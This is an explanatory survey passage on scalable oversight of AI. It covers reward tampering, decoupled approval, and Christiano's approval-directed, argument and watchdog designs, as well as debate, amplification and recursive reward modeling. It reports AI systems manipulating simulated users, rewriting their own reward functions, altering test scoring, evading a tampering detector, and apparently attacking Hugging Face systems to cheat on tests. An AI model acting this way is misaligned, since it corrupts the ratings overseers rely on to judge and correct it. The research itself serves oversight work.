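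An overseer might instead examine the numbers inside the network. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that does this. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a hidden trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

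## Can the robot interfere with its own ratings?

The simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball fooled people about the ball without changing them or the record of their answers. A robot could also raise its ratings by *tampering*, which means changing the overseer or the record. It might frighten the overseer into leniency, gradually make them easier to please, or alter an honest rating after they have entered it. Judging the robot's actions more carefully doesn't prevent tampering, because the robot can still influence the overseer's judgment or change the stored rating.

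*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward from gaming it, and gives two conditions for an incentive to tamper. The learner must be able to tamper, and tampering must raise the reward it observes. Neither condition requires a wish to deceive. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre met both conditions, and they pressed the button that switched it on until they forgot to eat.

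### An action that changes its own rating

Suppose the delivery robot has two actions. Delivering a parcel deserves a rating of 1. Bumping into the device that stores the ratings deserves 0, but adds 10 to the next rating the device records. The device therefore records 1 for a delivery and 10 for a bump. An algorithm that maximises the recorded rating will learn to bump the device, even though the overseer judged both actions correctly.

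A discount factor of 0 doesn't help, because the extra 10 points arrive with the next rating. Short-sighted learning, as in MONA, removes the robot's incentive to spend several steps preparing to tamper, but not its incentive to tamper when a single step is enough.

Africa and Ting proved a general version of this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). "Wireheading" is another name for tampering. Suppose tampering is always possible and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. Tampering is then worth at least 1 − r more than honest work at every discount factor below 1. An honest step earns at least 1 − r less on average than tampering, and later rewards can't make up the difference because a robot that tampers also gets the maximum at every later step.

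### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy that separates the action the robot takes from the action the overseer rates. At each decision:

1. The robot draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out one and submits the other to the overseer.
3. The overseer rates the submitted action as something the robot could do in this situation.
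4. The algorithm uses the recorded rating to make the submitted action more or less likely.

In the example, there are four possible combinations:

| Action carried out | Action submitted | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Deliver | 1 |
| Deliver | Bump | 0 |
| Bump | Deliver | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Bump | Bump | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Delivering gets 1 point more than bumping when submitted for rating, whatever the robot actually does. The robot may still bump the device occasionally, but that no longer gives bumping a higher rating than delivering.

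The policy-gradient version changes COACH's update rule in one place. It uses the submitted action k where COACH uses the action taken:

change in θ = α × (δ + c) × ∇π(s, k) / π(s, k)

Here δ is the overseer's true rating of k, and c is whatever the executed action added to the record. The robot draws the two actions independently, so c does not depend on k. This means that, on average, the part of the update that involves c equals the average of c times the average of ∇π(s, k) / π(s, k). The second average is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, and a change that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total. Tampering therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

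Suppose the robot delivers half the time, and θ is a single number that makes delivering more likely as it rises. The factor ∇π / π is 0.5 for delivering and −0.5 for bumping. Without tampering, the average push on θ, leaving out α, is ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. With decoupling, bumping adds 5 points on average to both ratings, so the push is still ½ × 6 × 0.5 − ½ × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the overseer instead rates the action taken, the push is ½ × 1 × 0.5 − ½ × 10 × 0.5 = −2.25, so the robot learns to bump.

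Q-learning needs a further correction. Early in training, the robot may mostly bump the device for a while. It then often submits bumping too, so high recorded ratings coincide with submissions of bumping even though neither draw influences the other. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to updates for actions the robot rarely submits. They ran each version 100 times on a two-action problem with the same numbers as this example. The corrected version clearly favoured the right action in 98% of runs, the uncorrected one in 15%, and ordinary learning from ratings in none.

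### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the robot might have submitted. If tampering replaces every rating with a fixed number, no algorithm can learn from the ratings. A harder case is an action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the overseer that persuasion is good. In the example, suppose bumping adds 10 points only when the robot has also submitted bumping. If the robot bumps with probability p, bumping gets an average rating of 10p when submitted, while delivering still gets 1. The robot then learns to bump if p starts above 10% and to deliver if it starts below. Uesato and colleagues thought decoupling might still work if the robot rarely picks such actions, but they didn't prove it.

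The overseer must also accurately rate an action that the robot usually hasn't taken. The overseer can't see how such an action turns out, so decoupled approval relies on their ability to predict its results. More directly, the overseer could rate each proposed action before the robot carries it out. Then the action couldn't affect its own rating either, but the robot would have to wait for a rating before every action.

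### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world called *REALab* (2020), where physical objects store the feedback. In these experiments, the distance between two blocks represented the rating, so an agent that moved a block changed the rating. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

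| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted Q-learning from ratings | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted policy gradient from ratings | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards not stored in blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

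The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental knocks. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from the short horizon. The short-sighted agents collected apples as intended, but tampered when they came across a block on the way. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

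The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true score, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would rate actions they never saw. Each result is also an average of only two training runs, and most runs took about 100 million steps.

The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every episode of tampering in a test on an ordinary agent that it hadn't learned from. An agent trained against the penalty eventually found a more gradual way to move the blocks, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, in which penalties prevented the reward hacks that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the others. Uesato and colleagues suggested keeping the detector out of training and using it to decide whether to release a system.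 They also recommended combining a penalty with a method such as theirs, so that undetected tampering at least brings the agent no extra reward.

### Why waiting makes it worse

If the overseer rates an action immediately, tampering can raise the rating only if it works immediately, but if the rating comes a month later, anything the action does to the overseer or the record during that month can raise it. On Arbital, Christiano warns about long delays for this reason, using the example of a plan that replaces the overseer with a more agreeable one.

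Suppose an honest overseer would rate plan A 0.5 and plan B 0.6. As a side effect, plan A has a 1% chance each day of putting in charge a lenient overseer who rates everything 1.

| When the rating happens | Chance that plan A has changed the overseer | Expected rating of plan A | Rating of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | 1% | 0.505 | 0.6 |
| After 30 days | 26% | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| After a year | 97% | 0.99 | 0.6 |

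After a month, the worse plan gets the higher rating, although nobody designed it to influence the overseer. Delaying the rating can make an honest overseer's judgment more accurate, as it did for the stacks of boxes, but it also gives plans more time to change who is judging.

### Christiano's defences

Christiano's first precaution was to judge a plan's safety before judging its success. Here, that means checking early whether the plan could compromise its own evaluation. He suggested having one AI devise the plan and another help with the check. This works only if the danger is visible in advance and the second AI does not also mislead the overseer.

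He also proposed paying nearly the maximum for honest behaviour and very little for a detected attempt at manipulation. Say ratings run from −1 to 1, honest work earns h, successful manipulation earns 1, and a detected attempt earns −1. If manipulation succeeds with probability p, it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it pays only when

p > (1 + h) / 2

If honest work earns 0.2, manipulation earns more on average when it succeeds more than 60% of the time. If honest work earns 0.9, manipulation has to succeed more than 95% of the time.

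This defence assumes that tampering can't push a rating above the maximum, which bumping the device did, and that the overseer can still enforce a low rating after detecting an attempt. It is weakest against a very capable system, whose attempts might nearly always succeed. Rating all honest work between 0.9 and 1 also leaves little room to distinguish good work from mediocre work. To keep ratings for honest work high, Christiano proposed asking an AI for better alternatives and giving a high rating whenever the original action is at least nearly as good. A robot with a difficult job can then still get a rating close to the maximum.

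His third idea was to add *safety valves*, which let a system earn reward by harmlessly exploiting a flaw in the overseer's judgment. For example, people could regularly stage arguments in which one AI has more information and more time to think, but has to defend an obviously false claim. If that AI wins, they have found a weakness they can fix.

Christiano argued on Arbital that a good episodic learner wouldn't lose on purpose to save a trick for a more valuable occasion. If it regularly passed up reward this way, a simple policy that took the reward would earn much more over many episodes, so the learner's regret would be large and it wouldn't be a good learner. The argument depends on the learner maximising its reward in each episode separately. People must also notice when the learner uses the trick to win, and the flaws that appear in harmless tests must resemble the dangerous ones.

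A drawback of safety valves is that they reward the learner for using the flaw. In 2024, Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery. Some of the models later rewrote their own reward function, which a model without this training never did. Training the flattery away greatly reduced the tampering but did not end it. A later remedy is to tell a model during training that exploiting flaws is allowed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes this as fairly successful at keeping the habit from spreading, though it has gaps. Safety valves might therefore work better if the learner is told that using the flaw is permitted.

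Christiano thought none of the problems with his proposal was clearly fatal, but he still wouldn't have wanted to rely on it. He preferred to find real arguments for security rather than a list of problems that seemed manageable.

### Do trained models tamper?

Africa and Ting gave two small language models a simple opportunity to interfere with their ratings by having them grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model learned to give its summaries nearly full marks, about 0.95, while their measured quality was only about 0.05. When the same model gave no grades and an outside measure set the reward, quality was about 0.20. Across the experiment, the models still overrated their summaries when their grades didn't affect the reward, but the grades exceeded quality by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when they set the reward.

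Changing the rater is harder to rule out, because a chatbot is meant to affect the person it talks to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the model learned to steer users towards following it. In another, only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise them and behave properly with everyone else. A person who reviewed 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

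Larger models have tampered with records when given access to them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 model altering the way a program measured its work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly. The share of runs with any kind of exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering was one of six categories of exploit and one of o3's main ones, but faking intermediate steps and using leaked answers made up more than half of all exploits.

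There are good reasons to think the concern is overstated. Even if a system has an incentive to tamper with its ratings, training can strengthen tampering only if the system tries it or something related. Some tests also tell a model to win a game it can't win honestly, so a model that cheats may be taking the instruction literally. Ordinary precautions also work well. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the scoring, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed about the same.

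Other results suggest that low exploit rates may not last. The two Claude models with no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions, although for any one model such a small increase could be chance. Rogero reports mixed findings on whether more capable models exploit flaws more often, but says the exploits have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts tests and AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

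Besides strengthening particular tricks, training may make a model act more on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of training, all before any safety training. They taught one copy of each version that its grader rewarded a certain coding style while its users or developers wanted the opposite, and taught a second copy the reverse. Versions from later in training more often used the style they believed the grader rewarded. In tests of honesty, a later version's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an earlier version's did. This isn't tampering, because a model can seek high ratings by doing good work, but a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could find ways to tamper that training never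 rewarded.

If a delivery robot can only drive, wait and ride lifts, engineers can protect its ratings by storing them on a computer the robot can't reach. They can't separate the robot from the overseer as completely if the overseer works in the same building and is affected by what the robot does.

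## How could other AIs help the overseer judge the robot?

The delivery robot's overseer has so far worked alone. Christiano wanted to give the overseer assistants about as capable as the system that controls the robot, by having AIs of the same kind check each other's work. He developed three designs for this in essays on his blog. He had probably written all three by February 2016, when the index of those essays, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, was last revised. The essays contain procedures and arguments but no experiments.

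### Asking the same system simpler questions

In the first design, the robot does whatever the system answers to the question "What should the AI do?" The overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh, scores some of these answers. Before scoring an answer, he can ask the same system further questions, and his scores for those answers train it too. Each question has a depth, which ensures that the questioning ends. The main question has depth M, and each follow-up has a depth one lower than the question that prompted it. At depth 0, Hugh has to judge without help.

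Each main question has some chance of triggering a review, which Arbital sets out in these steps:

1. Hugh sees the question and the system's answer.
2. If the depth is above 0, he asks as many follow-up questions as he likes.
3. He scores the answer from −1 to 1.
4. With probability ½, the question, answer and score become training data.
5. The procedure picks one of his follow-up questions at random and returns to step 1 with that question and its answer.

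Suppose M is 2 and the robot has a parcel for the second floor. The system answers that the robot should take the ramp. Hugh asks whether the ramp is clear and how long the next lift will take. The system answers "yes" and "four minutes", so Hugh gives the ramp a score of 0.8.

The procedure picks the question about the ramp, which has depth 1. To judge the "yes", Hugh asks what the ramp camera shows and whether anyone has booked the ramp. The system answers that the camera shows an empty ramp and that furniture movers have booked it from ten o'clock. It is now one minute to ten, so Hugh gives the "yes" a score of −0.7. The procedure then picks the question about the booking. This has depth 0, so Hugh opens the calendar himself, finds the booking and gives the answer a 1.

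The score of 0.8 for taking the ramp was too high, and the procedure doesn't correct it. But the low score for "yes" teaches the system to give better answers about ramps. The next time Hugh asks, he should hear about the movers and give the ramp a lower score. Good answers at depth 0 let him train good answers at depth 1, which let him judge the main answer.

Hugh also has to know what to ask. To help Hugh judge a long computer program, Christiano suggested rewarding an AI for finding bugs, then having another AI help check the bug-finder. This works only if the chain of checks ends in something simple enough for Hugh to judge by himself. When an answer depends on a skill that people lack, Hugh can ask how the system acquired it. Christiano compared this to persuading a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. They could check that a program had learned from correctly labelled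 pictures, that it labels pictures reliably, and that the new picture resembles the ones it learned from.

### How one wrong answer spoils the rest

Christiano rejected this design in *Handling adversarial errors* because a single mistake can defeat it. Suppose Hugh asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. He checks the answer by asking the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and gives a high score if the three answers are consistent. The procedure then picks one half at random and repeats the check. After about thirteen halvings, only one number is left, and Hugh can check whether it is prime.

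If the system wrongly treats 1 as a prime and gets every other number right, its main answer is wrong. Its answers are still consistent with each other, because the same error affects every range that contains 1. Only the one review in 8,000 that ends at the number 1 exposes the mistake. A robot's decision can depend on one small fact in the same way.

Theorists can often prove a limit on the total reward a learner will lose, but not on when it will lose it. The limit covers only mistakes that reduce the learner's reward, so if Hugh reviews a random 1% of decisions, on average 99 bad decisions go uncounted for every one he catches. If engineers train a system for a month and then release it without further training, the theory gives no limit on its mistakes after release.

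Christiano considered giving up on this kind of learning, or waiting until researchers understood it well enough to control its errors. He preferred to design systems that could survive a few errors at the worst possible moments. He admitted that his reasons for expecting such bad timing sounded outlandish. One was that training might select a model that performs well only in order to be selected, and that behaves differently once the stakes are high. If training continues and an honest alternative is available, each lapse makes training favor that model less, so it can misbehave only a limited number of times.

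### Alice, Bob and Hugh

In the second design, an AI looks for mistakes, so Hugh's checks are no longer chosen at random. Arbital's *Handling errors with arguments* introduces two reinforcement learners, Alice and Bob, who both know a good deal about the robot's situation and Hugh's preferences. Alice proposes an action, and the robot carries it out unless Bob challenges it. If Bob does, the two argue, Hugh decides who is right, and then the process starts again to find an action for the robot.

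| What happens | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't challenge | 1 | 0 |
| Bob challenges and Alice convinces Hugh | 1 | −1 |
| Bob challenges and convinces Hugh | −1 | 1 |

On average, Bob gains points from a challenge when he is more likely than not to win it. He can gain a point by explaining what is wrong with Alice's proposal to wedge the fire door open, but he would probably lose a point by objecting to a proposal to wait for the lift.

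Because Bob is a separate learner, it can also benefit from mistakes that Alice makes with complete confidence, which a search for uncertain cases would miss. Christiano expected the probability of a challenge to rise roughly in line with Bob's estimate of its chance of winning. There is still some chance of a challenge when that estimate is low, because a learner like Bob has to vary its choices.

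He did not settle the rules of the argument, though he thought the whole proposal might depend on them. In the earlier essay on Arbital, he suggested breaking a dispute into smaller questions and focusing on the ones the two sides disagree about. He also suggested that the smaller claims be predictions someone can test, and that the same AI argue both sides so that neither side has a more skilled speaker. Arguments between AIs later became a separate training method called debate.

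Alice or Bob might also win by manipulating Hugh. Christiano therefore added two *watchdogs*, Charlie and Denise, which are less able to manipulate people, for example because they are less intelligent or communicate in a more restricted way. Charlie sees each statement before Hugh does and may object that it is malicious. If Denise then defends the statement, the two argue, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. If Denise doesn't defend it, Charlie gets 1 and Denise gets 0. An AI found to have made a malicious statement loses the original argument. Charlie and Denise need watchdogs too, and so on down to AIs so simple that Hugh can recognise malice himself.

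### Why there should be few mistakes and few disputes

Christiano's proof rests on five assumptions:

1. There is always a nearly optimal action that Alice can find and honestly defend.
2. For every clearly worse action, Bob can find an honest argument that convinces Hugh it is worse.
3. Charlie can convince Hugh that a malicious statement is malicious.
4. Denise can defend any innocent statement.
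5. When nobody makes a malicious statement, the payoffs of the two sides in an argument add up to zero.

"Can" here allows for a learning period. Each AI does nearly as well in total as a strategy that always succeeds, and R is the largest shortfall, or regret, of any of them. The second assumption nearly follows from the first if Alice and Bob are equally capable, because Bob can attack a bad action by proposing a better one and defending it.

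The third and fourth assumptions imply that malicious statements seldom succeed. With those left aside, the rest of the argument is short:

- Alice could earn 1 in every round by proposing good actions and defending them. Each lost argument costs 2 points compared with that, so Alice loses at most R/2 arguments.
- Bob could earn 1 for every bad proposal by challenging it, and 0 in all other rounds. Bob's wins minus losses therefore can't fall short of the number of bad proposals by more than R. Bob wins at most R/2 arguments, so Alice makes at most R + R/2 = 1.5R bad proposals.
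- The same two limits allow at most 2R arguments in total.

If R is 20, Alice makes at most 30 bad proposals and Hugh settles at most 40 disputes, even if the robot makes a billion decisions. This guarantee is much stronger than any from random review, but it holds only if R stays at 20.

The second assumption requires a lot of Hugh. He would have approved the simulated robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball unless Bob could show him the trick, perhaps by suggesting another camera angle. To catch the copied painting, Bob would need to know that the original exists. Christiano suggested letting Bob inspect Alice's reasoning, which could help if the two run the same algorithm and it can interpret its own workings, but not if Alice's reasoning is opaque to Bob.

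*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* presents a later protocol for Alice and Bob with a weaker assumption about the judge. The judge may be wrong on a small share ε of the questions, and nobody knows which ones. Bob, whose job is to refute Alice, can change some of the judge's answers, because a case that survives hostile changes should also survive the judge's real errors.

### Twenty chances to object

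Thirty bad proposals are too many if one of them sends the robot down a staircase. Christiano's solution was to give Bob R chances, one after another, to challenge each proposal. The learner treats each chance as a separate episode, so if Bob passes up all R chances to challenge a bad proposal, it forfeits R points and uses up its whole allowance of regret. With R + 1 chances, missing a single bad proposal would exceed the limit. Bob still can't make many bad challenges, because it loses a point for each one that fails.

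Christiano acknowledged that this may look like a trick, and used a crude version of Bob to show why it makes sense. Imagine Bob as a weighted mixture of many learners, with more weight going to those that have done well. A regret limit of 20 then means that sensible learners hold at least 5% of the weight. The others may be solving the wrong problem, or waiting for an opportunity to do damage. One check picks a sensible learner 5% of the time, while twenty independent checks include at least one with probability

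1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Paying Bob twenty times as much for one check would not have this effect, because that check would still pick a bad learner up to 95% of the time. Even with twenty checks, a bad proposal could get past this Bob about a third of the time, and raising the probability of catching it to 99% would take about 90 checks. The argument from regret seemed to rule out such failures, but it is consistent with them if its limit applies to Bob's average loss, as it usually does for learners that choose at random.

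The checks take a lot of computing. If Bob thinks as long as Alice does, twenty checks multiply the thinking time for every decision by about 21, which is too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second. If R were 1,000, each check would have to take a hundred-thousandth of the time Alice spends on a decision to keep the added computing to 1%.

Christiano had several ideas for saving time, though he wasn't sure they would be enough. Bob could ask Alice to justify the proposal instead of working everything out again, or could reuse work from earlier checks. Bob could also check every action for immediate, irreversible harm but assess the quality of actions only occasionally. With the delivery robot, Bob would quickly check for stairs and people before every movement, and check less often for rudeness in the lift. If harm requires a long series of bad steps, Bob needs to check only often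 enough to stop the series before it causes harm.

### When regret grows

The guarantee is weak if R is large, and for reinforcement learning in general, R grows with the number of episodes. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with random payoffs. After T tries, its estimate of each option's average payoff is still off by about 1/√T, so it loses about that much per try. The total loss over T tries is therefore about T × 1/√T = √T.

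If the robot makes N decisions and Bob gets R chances at each, the number of episodes is T = R × N. Putting this into R = √T gives

R = √(R × N)

R² = R × N

R = N

The limit on disputes is now as large as the number of decisions, so Hugh may have to take part in every decision, and he might as well run the robot himself. At ten decisions a second, the robot makes N = 864,000 decisions a day, and Bob would need 864,000 chances at each one, or about 746 billion a day.

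With square-root regret, the simpler protocol, in which Bob gets one chance per decision, would still save Hugh time. T then equals N, so R is √N, or about 930 for a day's decisions. Hugh would settle at most about 1,900 disputes, but Alice could make about 1,400 bad proposals. The extra chances, which were meant to prevent every bad action, would remove that saving.

Christiano gave reasons to hope for a much smaller R. A learner that has already shown it can act well in the world may incur little further regret. R is smaller still if only catastrophes count, since it then measures how often a strategy that has always looked good can suddenly cause one. The learner also doesn't need to tell the best action from one that is almost as good. If there is a clear gap between the actions Alice should find and those Bob must stop, regret may depend on the size of the gap rather than the number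 of rounds. Christiano did not work out either mathematical argument in detail, and he accepted that keeping regret below the square root could become a key challenge.

### Checking one action in a hundred

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes the third design, which combines the first two and costs far less to run. It again has one learner, A, that proposes actions and another, B, that challenges them:

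1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the robot carries it out and moves on to the next decision.
2. Otherwise, B may challenge it. If B doesn't, the robot carries out the action and B gets 0.
3. If B does challenge it, the overseer steps in and can start any number of assistants, each a further pair of learners that follows the same steps.
4. With their help, the overseer gives A a payoff of 1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a payoff of 1 or −1 for the challenge.
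5. The robot takes no action yet, and A proposes again.

The assistants don't use the 99% shortcut, so B-type learners can challenge everything they propose. The assistants serve the same purpose as the follow-up questions in the first design, but without a fixed depth. As in counterfactual oversight, A can't tell in advance which proposals will count.

At ten decisions a second, B checks about 8,640 proposals a day in the third design, compared with more than 17 million if there were twenty chances at every decision. But this design is no longer meant to stop every bad action, because 99% of actions go ahead unchecked. That may be acceptable when the robot might block a corridor, but staircases need a separate safeguard.

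Christiano stressed that programmers could write this system with the methods of the time, which few proposals for very capable AI allowed. He expected it to perform poorly in most areas at first. He wanted it eventually to do any task that people can automate another way, without using many more resources or causing side effects the overseer would object to. For example, if engineers could build an AI that designs rockets because rockets help it make paperclips, they should be able to get the same rocket from an approval-directed agent.

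### Three hopes

The success of the third design depends on what Christiano called *explicability*, *efficacy* and *soundness*.

Explicability means the AIs are nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. An explanation may take much longer than the choice, but it must be rigorous enough to distinguish right actions from wrong ones. The AIs must also be able to learn good behaviour from feedback on their explanations alone. Explicability may be the hardest of the three for robots. Christiano gave the example of a drone, which is much easier to train on how well it flies than to train to explain why a particular motor command suits a particular moment.

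Efficacy means that an overseer with AI assistants can judge a proposal as well as if the overseer were as intelligent as the assistants. The overseer may train the assistants in any way, but has no outside source of right answers, so all the guidance must come from the overseer's own choices. Christiano knew of no research on people working with one version of a learning system to understand the next.

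Both hopes are easy to meet when the overseer can let the robot try something and see how it goes. If the delivery robot chooses a new route to the lifts, the overseer can time the trip and doesn't need an explanation. Explanations matter when the overseer can't recognise success, when the results take years to appear, or when the trial itself would let the robot interfere with the judgment.

Soundness means that A can't learn to get high scores for bad actions by defeating the evaluation. A might defeat it with an action that no critic can find fault with, or one whose description alone damages the overseer's judgment or software. The overseer can find some of these weaknesses by running the procedure, seeing which attacks work and fixing the flaws. But this works only if people can tolerate a few successful attacks.

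### Why Christiano dropped the watchdogs

In the second design, the watchdogs were supposed to ensure soundness by screening every statement before Hugh read it. Christiano later concluded that they did not reliably do so. Charlie was trusted because a less intelligent AI would be less able to devise a manipulative message. But Charlie reads what Alice and Bob write, so a clever AI could give Charlie an idea that Charlie would never have had and would then pass on or act on. Charlie's limited intelligence therefore doesn't show that Charlie is safe, and B or another assistant might as well do the screening.

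This also weakens the theorem about Alice and Bob. The proof uses the watchdogs to show that malicious statements seldom succeed, and without them that step becomes another assumption. Christiano remarked that the failure "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come" and kept the simpler design.

The third design replaces the watchdogs with experience and advice from other AIs. By the time people use a new system, they and their assistants will have dealt with many slightly weaker ones, and each overseer can consult other AIs as capable as the one under review. This may work against a lie, which B or an assistant can rebut before the overseer gives a score, but it may not work against a threat, or an attack on the overseer's computer that registers approval before anyone has consulted B. Christiano was unsure how well the design would withstand such attacks once the AIs were much more intelligent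 than their users. He suggested training the AIs to imitate people instead of seeking approval, or having the overseer judge how the AIs think as well as what they propose, and so penalise a search for security holes before it finds any.

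## Do debate and recursive oversight fix the weaknesses?

Christiano's essays left open how AIs should argue in front of an overseer. In 2018, he and colleagues at OpenAI published two training methods, debate and iterated amplification, that developed his ideas. A group at DeepMind published a related method, recursive reward modeling.

Suppose the delivery robot brings a parcel to a laboratory and finds the door locked. It can leave the parcel in the corridor or take it back to the mail room, and the overseer can't tell from the video which is better.

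### Debate

Debate is meant for overseers who would miss a flaw by themselves but could recognise it if someone pointed it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
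4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both learn from the result.

One AI argues that the robot should leave the parcel because the recipient wants it today, and the other argues that the robot should take it back because the label says to keep the contents cold. The first replies that the label allows two hours at room temperature and that the recipient's meeting ends in twenty minutes. If the second has no answer, the judge only has to check the label and the calendar. A robot needs a separate debate for each action during training, but afterwards it can act on its first answer without debating.

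Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues wanted to test experimentally. When the claim holds, debate fixes the weakness that made Christiano reject his first design. In the prime-counting example, a random series of halvings had only a 1 in 8,000 chance of ending at the number the system got wrong. In a debate, the opponent chooses which half to examine, so an opponent who knows the right answers can lead the judge to the mistake every time.

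Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who checks one AI's answers can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, and that the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in applying the rules.

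"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The honest side won for 88.9% of pictures, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. The debaters were search programs that could consult the judge thousands of times before each move. They also couldn't lie about a pixel, so the liar had fewer ways to mislead the judge than in a real argument.

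### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a city's transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up the training examples from smaller tasks:

1. The overseer splits a question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the AI answer these, and the overseer combines the answers.
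3. A second model learns to imitate the overseer's splitting and combining, so that it can produce many more examples.
4. The AI learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The overseer repeats the process with the improved AI, which can now help with harder questions.

For the laboratory parcel, the overseer might ask what it contains, how long the contents can stay warm and when someone will collect it. Once the AI can answer the whole question in one step, it can help plan an entire delivery round. In this version the AI copies answers instead of earning ratings, so training doesn't directly reward it for impressing the overseer. The researchers expected many applications to use a learned reward instead, which would bring that incentive back.

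Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five mathematical tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program served as the overseer. The AI learned almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice the computing. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 answers from the program per task, whereas learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The results show that an AI can learn a task when given only a way of splitting it up, but the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't shown whether people can split up real tasks.

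### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues kept the overseer's ratings and the reward model, and added AI assistants for cases where the result is too technical or complicated for a person to rate alone:

1. The overseer trains a first agent, using ratings, on a task simple enough to judge unaided.
2. That agent helps the overseer rate a more capable agent.
3. The more capable agent helps to rate the next one, and so on.

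One assistant might learn to read parcel labels and report how to store the contents, while another might learn to predict when people will collect their parcels. The overseer would read both reports before rating the robot's choice at the laboratory door.

Recursive reward modeling requires judging a result to be easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as finding it, unless the AI also has to explain its answer. The assistants that help the overseer judge must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a parcel blocks the fire exit, the robot may learn to leave parcels there. Leike and colleagues suggested training another agent to look for such gaps. The robot still maximises a learned reward, so it can exploit the reward model's errors. They called this possibly the greatest weakness of reward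 modeling, recursive or not.

### Arguments too long to check

A perfect debater can find any flaw in an argument, but a real one may know that the argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest AI divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Its opponent has to pick out a false claim to win, but can't do so because it can't find the factors. Researchers reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen unplanned in experiments.

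One remedy is to make the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the argument is.

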